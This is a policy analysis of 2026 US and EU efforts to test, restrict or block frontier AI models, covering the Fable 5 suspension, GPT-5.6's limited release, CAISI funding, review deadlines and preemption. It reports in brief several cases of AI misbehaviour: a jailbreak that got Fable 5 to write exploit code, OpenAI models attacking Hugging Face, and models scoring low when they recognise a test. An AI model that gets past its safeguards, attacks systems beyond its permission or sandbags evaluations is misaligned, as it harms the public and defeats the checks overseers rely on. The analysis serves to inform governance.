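On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amodei published his call for blocking power the next day. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing the models without a licence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

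The cause was the Amazon researchers' report on a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Using their method, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports David Sacks's claim that the method could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes later tests in which every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

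If those tests are right, the report was poor grounds for withdrawing a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. There was still a reasonable case for caution. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards. Its decision to sell Fable 5 therefore depended on those safeguards, and officials who had just learned of a way past them could not immediately know how extensive the bypass was.

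The legal basis was export control. Commerce can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and confidentially, without the public consultation a new regulation normally needs. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. In applying these rules, Commerce treated letting someone use a model as releasing its technology.

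Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that it is. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Commerce's export bureau had explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a "release" under the export rules, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside those rules. The letter also cited a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered foreign nationals from every country.

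The government's best reply is probably that a rival could use distillation, which means training its own model on large numbers of another model's answers. Anthropic has often warned about this, so it can't easily dismiss the concern. But the export rules don't treat compiled software as a deemed export merely because an engineer might laboriously reconstruct the source code, and distillation is similar. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face, but he notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access because they had not traditionally covered it.

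A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June. Three days later, Commerce allowed listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, but its letter, reproduced in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), left Fable 5 restricted. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

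By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding work more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. That makes the repair look modest, so it is unclear why the model had to be offline while Anthropic made it.

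Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for government research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the decision to lift the controls as a response to the company's security commitments. The Tunisian site Noqta reports that Commerce warned it could restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if "circumstances change". If Noqta is right, government supervision replaced the ban on terms that no legislature had debated.

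### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The White House's cyber and science offices asked, but did not order, OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI complied on 26 June, when about 20 companies got access. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including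 those who defend computer systems. It also said that the strongest version had not crossed the critical cyber threshold in OpenAI's own safety framework.

CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The company announced on 7 July that the general release would follow on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. A White House official denied reports that the administration had given a "green light," telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on releases rested entirely with the companies (*Scoop*, 2026).

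The official was technically right. Commerce had not sent OpenAI a licence requirement, and Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. But two weeks earlier the government had taken a competitor's models off the market, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion.

### What the restrictions prove

Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes the Fable order as a reversal of the administration's promise not to license AI models. The promise in the White House order of 2 June was narrower, because its clause on licensing covers only the section on frontier models and a later clause preserves every agency's existing legal powers. Officials could therefore impose a licence under export law without breaching the text of the June order, though the effect was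 what its critics had feared.

Opponents of blocking power can fairly conclude that officials may stop a model on thin evidence, because the government published no findings and gave Anthropic no detailed reasons at the time. Supporters can reply that all of this happened without a statute, so refusing to pass one would not keep the government from blocking models and would only leave officials without standards or a deadline. The supporters have the stronger argument, because their proposals would at least require evidence that a court could review.

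However, a statute would prevent a repeat only if it also limited the older powers. Anthropic's protections would constrain the new agency's use of its new authority, but an administration that found them inconvenient could still send an "is informed" letter. Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to restrict a domestic release on safety grounds, perhaps with a short emergency exception. Anthropic's framework does not include such a provision.

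Neither case shows how often a mandatory test would stop a model. US and British government evaluators helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, and the release went ahead. A company that examined the model separately raised the problem. A system limited to refusing permission before launch could not have dealt with it, which is a good reason to include a power of withdrawal after launch as well.

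### The case against a veto

The case against a power to block releases has four premises: the tests are too immature, politicians will abuse a veto, delay is costly, and disclosure and liability are enough. There is a good deal of truth in the first three, but they mostly support limiting the power rather than rejecting it.

Immature tests can produce false alarms. METR could not settle on a reliable figure for one of GPT-5.6's main abilities, and experts still disagree about how serious a jailbreak has to be. Anthropic warned that if officials applied the standard used against Fable 5 to every developer, new releases would essentially halt. The consequences depend largely on who has the burden of proof. A developer that had to prove nobody could bypass its safeguards could probably release nothing, whereas if evaluators had to demonstrate a specific and serious danger, weak tests would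 mostly lead to too few bans.

A legislator who distrusts the tests can set a high bar for blocking a release and require a second team to repeat the result before a ban becomes permanent. Some dangerous models would still be released, whereas now all of them are. Customers and officials might also take a pass as proof of safety, which is a reason to publish what the test did not cover.

The fear of political abuse has more support than it did before June. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with the company. The government reportedly planned no similar controls on models with comparable abilities. The restriction on GPT-5.6 later that month weakens the theory that officials were singling out Anthropic, but it also spread the uncertainty to another company.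 Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy nonprofit, told Bloomberg Government that companies would end up "competing for political favors" (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026).

Requiring the agency to go to court is the best protection against this. A judge can ask for the evidence, compare the treatment of rival models and throw out a case brought from spite. Courts are slow, so the agency also needs the temporary measures that Anthropic proposes, with an expiry date. An administration could still abuse a temporary ban during an important launch, but it would soon have to defend its reasons in public.

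Delay also does harm, including to safety. Two days after the Fable order, more than a hundred technology and cybersecurity executives wrote to the government that the order had deprived defenders of the best models "without any real risk to justify it". Their companies were using such models to find flaws before attackers did. An unnamed lawyer told Bloomberg Government that developers might also become less willing to share models voluntarily if they thought faulty tests could lead to drastic action. That is a real risk under a voluntary system, but developers could not opt out if testing were mandatory.

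The June restrictions lasted only 18 and 13 days, and officials reopened Mythos 5 to approved US organisations after two weeks. A law could reduce the harm further by letting defenders keep access while the public waits, but choosing the defenders would give officials another favour to grant. Repeated delays would also hurt a company whose best model may lead the field for only a few months. The harm from delay is therefore a good reason for quick decisions and narrow bans, but not for allowing the sale of a model with a confirmed, serious danger.

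The weakest premise is that disclosure and liability are enough. Disclosure works mainly through customers, but the victims of an engineered pandemic may not be customers of the company whose model helped cause it. They cannot protect themselves by being cautious, and the customers who could boycott the model have little reason to.

The threat of a lawsuit can make a developer more careful beforehand, which is the reasoning behind Anthropic's 2024 letter. But liability cannot undo a catastrophe or fully compensate the victims of the largest ones. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated the cost of Covid-19 to the United States alone at about $16 trillion, while Bloomberg put Anthropic's value in June at more than $900 billion. A company cannot pay more than it has, so beyond that amount, greater possible harm does not increase the threat of damages. Victims might also struggle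 to prove which model the attacker had used.

These arguments don't apply equally to every risk. Cyberattacks vary widely in size, and a developer can often repair a faulty safeguard while defenders patch their systems, so disclosure, fines and liability can limit much of the harm. Biological attacks give the attacker a larger advantage and can cause much greater harm, as Amodei notes. The case for a veto is therefore strongest for biology, although both uses of government pressure in June concerned cybersecurity.

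### Laws and bills that can stop a model

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can test a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. If its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. Where necessary, it can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

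The Commission could first enforce these powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. The powers come close to an agency ban, but a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before release. The Commission also has authority only over the EU market. A developer could withdraw a model from the EU and keep selling it elsewhere, and a pathogen that somebody made there with the model's help could still spread to Europe.

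In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar developers of the most advanced AI systems from deploying them unless they take part. Violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Developers would also have to provide code, training data, model weights and other information on request.

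The bill is tough on developers that avoid the test but much less clear about what happens to those that fail it. As introduced, it requires developers to participate and cooperate before they can deploy a model, but it does not require them to pass. A developer could hand over everything, receive an alarming report and still meet that condition. However, the department would have to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress, which could then add a pass requirement. Hassabis's plan would follow the same sequence, but he has already said what the later requirement should be.

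Newer proposals focus on emergencies. A bipartisan House bill that Representative Ted Lieu sponsored in July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Its sponsors cited the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the criterion is whether a system could cause "catastrophic harm". This power would be useful for faults that appear after launch, but it would come too late for a model whose weights were already public.

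Senate negotiators have considered letting the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a September Reuters report on a draft that would grant this power, give AI companies a duty of care, and override state AI laws. Because states could lose some of their own means of dealing with a dangerous model, the federal blocking power would have to work well.

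## Which models are tested, when, and for how long

The power to block a release is useless if nobody has tested the model. Whether a test happens at all depends on several terms that look administrative: the date the duty begins, the time allowed, the models covered and the exceptions.

### When the duty begins

OpenAI wants mandatory evaluation to begin "once CAISI has sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". The blueprint gives no date or measure of readiness, and it doesn't specify who would decide that CAISI is ready. Anthropic instead sets a six-month limit for engaging an evaluator, which would apply no matter how few evaluators existed by then.

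OpenAI's caution is reasonable. An office required to test every frontier model before it had enough staff would produce poor tests and long delays, and might discredit outside testing altogether. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that CAISI would be building several first-of-their-kind capabilities at once, a common reason new agencies underdeliver.

But a readiness condition without a date can postpone the duty indefinitely. Congress and the administration control CAISI's budget and staff, so a government that disliked the mandate could keep CAISI small instead of repealing the mandate. The office has already had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* cites a Washington Post report that White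 House officials were worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in.

Anthropic's fixed date allows six months, which may not be enough time to create a supply of competent evaluators. If legislators chose the enforcement option that penalises the use of unqualified evaluators, a developer that could find only a poor evaluator might break the law through no fault of its own. Still, the deadline gives developers a reason to help evaluators grow, whereas under OpenAI's terms developers lose nothing if testers are scarce.

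A statute could set a firm date and begin with a narrow requirement, such as biological tests of the few most capable models. Illinois similarly delayed its audits until 2028. If Congress wanted to keep a readiness condition, it could have a body outside the Commerce Department, such as the Government Accountability Office, judge readiness, and start the duty after two years even if that condition had not been met.

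### CAISI's money and staff

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The congressional statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ guarantees at least $55 million for NIST's AI research as a whole but sets no minimum for CAISI. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, says CAISI has about $15 million available, including a loan from a federal technology fund. ABC News reports that CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

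IFP estimates the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people at CAISI and $10 million for fewer than 30, with nothing left for computing or contractors.

If CAISI did all of its 40-odd evaluations between August 2024, when it signed its first agreements with developers, and May 2026, it averaged about two a month. But that total includes assessments of Chinese models that anyone can download, and it doesn't show how thorough each evaluation was, so it is weak evidence that CAISI could complete two full pre-release tests a month.

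Several people have proposed larger budgets. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* gives the highest estimate, for an enlarged centre with its own high-security computing.

| Source of the figure | Yearly amount | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte | $20 million | Authorised for fiscal 2027 to 2032 |
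| IFP, limited version | $26 million | Basic evaluations and standards |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Includes $16 million for expansion |
| IFP, fully equipped version | $84 million | Everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of CAISI |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million | A higher authorisation for the same bill |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million | Running costs, after $155–275 million to set up |

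The House science committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill in June. It would give CAISI the statutory basis it still lacks. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no law sets out the office's responsibilities, so a commerce secretary could probably narrow them without asking Congress. The bill authorises funding, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. It also caps the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire. Obernolte, a Republican, offered amendments to remove the cap and raise the funding, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have supported the extra money, according to FedScoop.

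The next budget is still unsettled. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary of their spending bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no figure for CAISI. Stopgap government funding expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

More money would help CAISI less than the table suggests if it couldn't hire the right people. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that computing isn't the main constraint, because running a model costs far less than training one. Salaries and classified facilities are harder to provide. The special hiring powers that OpenAI proposes would speed up recruitment but wouldn't close the pay gap with industry. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*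 describes CAISI's current mandate as leading "unclassified evaluations", so the classified tests OpenAI wants would also expand its role.

### Why developers want a deadline

If testing is compulsory and has no deadline, the evaluator can block a release by doing nothing. The developer then has no decision to appeal and no evidence to contest, because the evaluator never refused permission. US law lets a company sue an agency over unreasonable delay, but the case could easily last longer than the model's commercial life. OpenAI doesn't want CAISI to have a veto, and a compulsory test with no time limit would unintentionally give it one.

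The fear that officials will be slow also has a good precedent. Before Congress introduced deadlines for drug reviews in 1992, the Food and Drug Administration often took two years or more to approve a new medicine, while patients it might have helped waited. AI developers release new versions much more often than drug companies release new drugs, so even a delay of a few months would matter to them.

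A deadline is a fair condition. The problem is OpenAI's rule that a developer may release the model if CAISI misses the deadline. The rule covers delays from "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", and the last category could include almost anything, even the developer's own slowness in answering questions. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests "a time-limited extension rather than an automatic green light".

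Neither of the other proposals has this rule. Anthropic sets no deadline for the evaluator, and under one of its enforcement options a rushed evaluation would count as a violation. Hassabis wants developers to share models "up to 30 days before release", as they may under the White House's voluntary review. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that shared a model two days before launch would still comply.

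### A queue with two teams

Suppose CAISI has two teams that each need 30 days to test a model, so together they can test about 24 models a year. Suppose also that developers submit 30 models, spread evenly over the year, and that the law allows 60 days for each.

Nobody would notice the shortage at first, because models would wait only a little before testing started. The wait would grow by about a week every month. After about four months, a new submission would wait 30 days and its test would only just finish in time. From then on, developers would have to release at least six models a year untested. The number could be higher, because a team that ran out of time partway through a test would have spent days it could have used on another model.

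| Arrangement | What happens to the 30 models |
|---|---|
| Two teams, release after 60 days | About six a year go out untested, starting after about four months |
| Two teams, one 30-day extension, then release | About six a year go out untested, starting after about eight months |
| Two teams, no release until the test is finished | Every model gets a test, but the wait grows by about three months each year |
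| Three teams, release after 60 days | CAISI can test 36 a year, so models go out untested only when many arrive together |

A third team would solve most of the problem. A ten-person team would cost about $3.5 million a year at IFP's rate, which is little compared with the budgets under discussion, but CAISI would still have to find the staff.

An extension mainly helps when submissions bunch together, but it can't make up for a permanent shortage of staff. Submissions may bunch together if rivals hurry to match each other's releases. If five models arrived on the same day, two teams could test four of them within 60 days, and the fifth would be released untested even if both teams had been idle the month before. A 30-day extension would let them test all five.

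The third row of the table shows the delay developers fear. With no automatic release and too few testers, a model submitted after two years would wait about six months for testing to start. Congress could avoid this by tying CAISI's budget to the number of submissions, for example through a fee on each one, so that developers would fund the testing capacity that prevents delays to their own products.

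If CAISI tested models in the order they arrived, a developer could make a major model less likely to be tested by submitting several minor versions just before it. CAISI should be able to test the riskiest models first, so that the models it doesn't test are mostly minor ones.

US merger law has a form of extension that CAISI could copy. Companies planning a large merger must notify the authorities and usually wait 30 days before going ahead, or longer if officials ask for more information. CAISI could have one 30-day extension if it explained in writing why it needed the time. When the extension ran out, it could publish the results it had and a list of unfinished tests, so that customers would know what hadn't been checked. The developer could still release the model, as OpenAI wants.

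### What deadlines did to drug reviews

Drug regulation provides the best evidence on how deadlines affect the quality of a review. The FDA accepted deadlines for most of its decisions in return for the industry fees it gets under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. The deadlines were originally 12 months for a standard application and six for a priority one. The agency can meet a deadline by rejecting a drug, and a drug whose review is late stays off the market.

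Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals had begun to cluster in the weeks just before the FDA's review deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind the FDA requires on a label.

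Both figures are very imprecise because few drugs are ever withdrawn. The 95% confidence intervals were 1.3 to 27.8 for withdrawals and 1.2 to 20.5 for warnings. FDA staff led by Clark Nardinelli replied in the same journal that the study contained data errors and that their own analysis didn't support its finding. Carpenter's team corrected its data and stood by the main conclusion. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems. They suggested that the deadlines had cut short the last stage of deliberation.

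The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. These studies were not experiments, so the drugs approved at the last minute may have been harder cases. That explanation isn't fully convincing, because drugs approved after the deadline were presumably harder still, yet they were in the comparison group, which had fewer problems.

Faster access to drugs under the 1992 act also saved well over 100,000 years of life, according to Philipson and colleagues' *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), which put the loss from drugs that proved unsafe at no more than about 56,000 years. The act's fees also paid for more reviewers, so the deadlines were only partly responsible for the gain and the loss.

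For AI, the research supports setting a deadline and giving the evaluator enough staff to meet it without rushing. OpenAI's rule would put CAISI under a pressure that FDA reviewers don't face. An FDA reviewer who needs more time can keep an unsafe drug off the market, but if CAISI missed its deadline, it would lose its only chance to test the model before release. It might therefore file a thin report on day 59, and its statistics would still show that it met every deadline.

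American drug law once allowed automatic release as well. Under a 1938 act, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected or postponed the date. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already in use in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the time the company gave up in March 1962, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Congress abolished automatic approval that year. OpenAI's blueprint gives CAISI no comparable power to delay a release when the evidence is inadequate.

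### Which developers and models are covered

Anthropic's framework would cover only companies that develop models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. A company would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The computing threshold is fairly low. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so ten thousand of them would reach 10²⁵ operations in about a month. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost roughly $14 million. The money test therefore excludes many more companies than the computing test. A startup with few sales that spent $900 million a year on research could train a very capable model without being required to have it tested.

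There are good reasons to base the threshold on revenue and spending. Companies know these figures in advance, regulators can check them, and small firms avoid a cost they could hardly afford. But a small firm's model can help someone make a pathogen just as well as a large firm's can. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

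Hassabis would select models for testing by their capabilities from the start. A model would count as "Frontier-class" if it reached certain scores on benchmarks that the standards body chose and regularly updated. Models below those scores would be exempt. This approach would cover a dangerous model however little it cost to develop, and it could apply to foreign and open models too.

His approach has two problems. Someone has to run the benchmarks to determine whether a model needs testing, and the developer would benefit from a score just below the threshold. The thresholds could also rise as the best models improve. A model that could help with a biological weapon in 2026 would be no less dangerous in 2028 just because other models had surpassed it, so thresholds for dangerous abilities should stay fixed unless society's defences improve.

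OpenAI gives no thresholds and only asks that the requirement be "narrowly targeted at the most capable systems". The Institute for Security and Technology compares the audit and evaluation to a tollbooth that a startup reaches when it enters the frontier tier. Whether the requirement protects small companies or entrenches large ones depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays for the audit and evaluation.

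A law could use computing power to decide which developers must run a short set of standard tests, and the results to decide which models need a full evaluation. The EU's AI Act already considers both computing power and capabilities to some extent. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and lets the European Commission designate other models based on what they can do.

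### When an updated model needs a new test

Developers change their models so often that no evaluator could fully test every change. In the queue above, exempting six minor updates would cut the submissions from 30 to the 24 that two teams can handle. OpenAI therefore has good reason to ask for "clear thresholds" for re-evaluation, but it doesn't propose any.

Anthropic offers the most usable wording, though it applies to developers' own system cards. A developer would have to publish a new card if a model it put on general release was "materially more capable" in one of the four risk categories than anything it had deployed before. It would also need one if it released a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability. The second trigger is especially useful because removing a filter can immediately make a model more dangerous without changing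 its abilities.

The same triggers could determine when outsiders must test a model, with two changes. They should cover restricted models like Mythos 5, which "general release" leaves out, and they should compare each new version with the last one an outsider tested. Otherwise a developer could make ten updates that each raised a dangerous ability by 3%, none of them material on its own, and end up with a model about a third more capable than the one the evaluator saw.

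Anthropic ties outside evaluation to the six-monthly risk reports rather than to releases. A model released a week after one report could be on sale for nearly six months before the next, and the evaluator's review would come even later. Regular reviews are good for catching risks that build up gradually, including those from internal models, but are a poor substitute for a test before launch. A legislator who wanted both could require an outside test whenever a release triggered a new system card.

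European rules treat an updated model as the same model, so the duty to assess it lasts for the model's whole life. METR's example framework shows how a developer might apply this. The developer would run light, possibly automated tests each time the effective computing power behind a model doubled, after each later phase of training, and before giving the model new tools. It would run a full assessment after any material change in the model's abilities, tendencies or use. Its most capable models would get a full assessment at least every six months, unless nothing relevant had changed or a more capable model was less than a month away.

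### The exceptions in the EU code

Signatories of the EU's code of practice normally have to get independent outsiders to evaluate their models, with two exceptions. One covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process or was on the market before the code. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other difference that would increase the risk. The exception applies to each risk separately, so a model could need an outside test for cyberattacks but not for biology.

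Exempting a new model from outside testing because it is no more capable than a tested one is sensible when the new model is a smaller, cheaper version. The weakness is that the developer makes the comparison. Lightweight benchmarks may miss an ability that only appears with better tools or more effort, and a model that recognises a test may score lower than it could. A regulator could check a random sample of developers' comparisons at modest cost.

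The other exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. Like OpenAI's rule on missed deadlines, this exception lets a developer skip the outside test when testers are scarce. But the European rule requires the developer to show that it searched and still send its own assessment to the AI Office, which can evaluate the model itself.

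A developer could also use the exception after a half-hearted search, by offering a low fee, little access or only a few days for the work and then reporting that nobody suitable had applied. A stricter version would require the developer to notify the regulator as soon as the search failed, publish the terms it had offered, and accept an evaluator that the regulator found.

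## Whose rules count: federal preemption and credit for EU or federal compliance

From January 2027, a company that sells a frontier model in both the United States and Europe will have to follow rules from California, New York, Illinois and the European Union that cover largely the same risks. Developers want fewer sets of rules, or at least less repetition. They ask for preemption, deemed compliance and common standards, three requests that politicians and reporters often treat as one.

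### Three requests and one example

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same matter. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can forbid states to regulate something even if it sets no federal rule in its place. Under deemed compliance, the state law stays in force, but a developer can satisfy it by meeting another law or agreement. Under common standards, each government keeps its own law and accepts the same audit or test as evidence.

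California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A whistleblower could, for example, tell the attorney general that a developer released a model without running the biological tests it had promised in its framework.

- If Congress had preempted SB 53, the attorney general would have no case under it. Only federal officials could act, unless Congress had also given states a role in enforcing the federal law.
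- If California treated a testing agreement with CAISI as compliance, the developer could reply with a copy of its agreement and the case would be over. It wouldn't matter whether CAISI had tested this model for biology.
- If California and Illinois used common audit standards, the attorney general could ask for the audit the developer had already obtained for Illinois, find the missing tests in it, and sue. The developer would save the cost of a second audit and nothing else.

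### OpenAI's position from 2025 to 2026

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House proposals for President Trump's AI action plan. It asked for relief from the "781 and counting" AI-related bills then before state legislatures, and offered to share data voluntarily with the federal government. Developers would have avoided binding state duties in return for data sharing that they could later stop. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), an opinion article by the lawyer Oliver Roberts, supported the request.

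On 12 August 2025, while SB 53 was before the California legislature, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom asking the state to treat a frontier developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a similar framework, or had a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had already signed the code and had an agreement with CAISI, so it would have met California's requirements on the day they took effect without doing anything new.

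In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI again asks for preemption but offers much more in return. Under its "reverse federalism" proposal, Congress would copy the common core of the California, New York and Illinois laws, add a formal role for CAISI, and then displace state laws on the same frontier risks. States would keep their authority over matters such as youth protection, electricity and AI education. OpenAI also asks for common standards so that audits are "interoperable" across jurisdictions.

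It is unclear whether preemption would begin before compulsory testing. OpenAI wants preemption once the federal framework is "in place", but CAISI would start compulsory testing only when it was ready. If "in place" means that Congress has passed the law, states could lose their authority years before the first compulsory test.

OpenAI wants states to act in the meantime. In July its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), urged them in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* to pass laws that mirror one another and so create "a de facto national standard". These laws would all include safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. Lehane warned states against "mission creep", including technical reviews that federal experts could do better. If every state followed this advice and Congress passed nothing, no American law would require outside testing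 of frontier models.

### What California already accepts

Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks after OpenAI's letter. The law includes a much narrower form of deemed compliance than OpenAI wanted. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead.

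The clause has two good protections. First, a developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it breaks California law, so even a voluntary federal guidance document would become binding on a developer that chose it. Second, the office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

But the clause covers only incident reporting. A developer still has to publish a safety framework and follow it, whatever it does for the federal government. Under a separate provision, the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A testing agreement would rarely create such a conflict, because it would have to forbid something that California requires.

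There is no public sign that the office has designated anything, and it has had few options. No federal statute requires frontier developers to report safety incidents, and California can't easily compare its rules with a federal testing framework that the White House won't publish. The Super Intelligence Force's planned system for reporting breaches and jailbreaks might eventually qualify if officials publish its rules.

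### Credit for an agreement a company can leave

OpenAI's 2025 letter had a reasonable argument behind it, since a developer with a CAISI agreement may face tougher technical scrutiny than California would give it. CAISI can examine a model with reduced safeguards and use government experts, while SB 53 doesn't require an outside test.

But SB 53 mainly requires developers to tell the public what they do, while the public learns very little from CAISI's tests, especially since officials reportedly ordered it to stop publishing. Giving developers credit for the agreement would have replaced public disclosure with private testing. It would also have made California's law depend on an agreement that the state hadn't signed, the federal government could renegotiate, and the developer could leave at any time. A legislature could require the state duties to resume when the developer leaves, but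 California would still have no say over how well CAISI did its work in the meantime.

The EU code is a firmer basis for credit. Signing it is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties bind any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, so a company that left the code would have to show compliance some other way. The European Commission can fine companies that break the rules.

However, a company that signs the code and has an excellent compliance record in the EU could still release a model in California that EU officials had never assessed. Some models are never sold in Europe, and Anthropic has restricted Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations. The code also lets developers skip outside evaluation in some cases. Credit for signing would help some companies more than others, because Meta refused to sign in July 2025 and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

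A state could give credit for a finished assessment of a particular model. The developer would submit the full report, and the state would accept it for the risks it covered. The developer would then get credit for work an outsider had completed, which is presumably what OpenAI had in mind, but not for merely signing an agreement.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's framework says Congress should preempt state law only if it enacts a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, Congress should displace state law only for the functions it has expressly taken over, such as catastrophic-risk testing or the licensing of evaluators. The framework adds that courts should resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states and that federal compliance shouldn't protect a developer from liability under state law.

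The term "strongest measures" needs a definition. The framework's power to ban further releases is stronger than anything in its mandatory provisions, but Anthropic presents that power as one of several possible approaches. On a strict reading, Congress would have to include it before preempting anything. A developer's lobbyist could answer that Anthropic only mentioned the power as an option and didn't propose it. Anthropic could resolve this by listing the measures it considers essential.

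Anthropic's record is fairly consistent with its terms. In June 2025, Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and that September the company endorsed SB 53 before it became law.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

In its submission for the same 2025 action plan, Google asked the administration to support federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models. Google wanted a unified national framework focused on national security.

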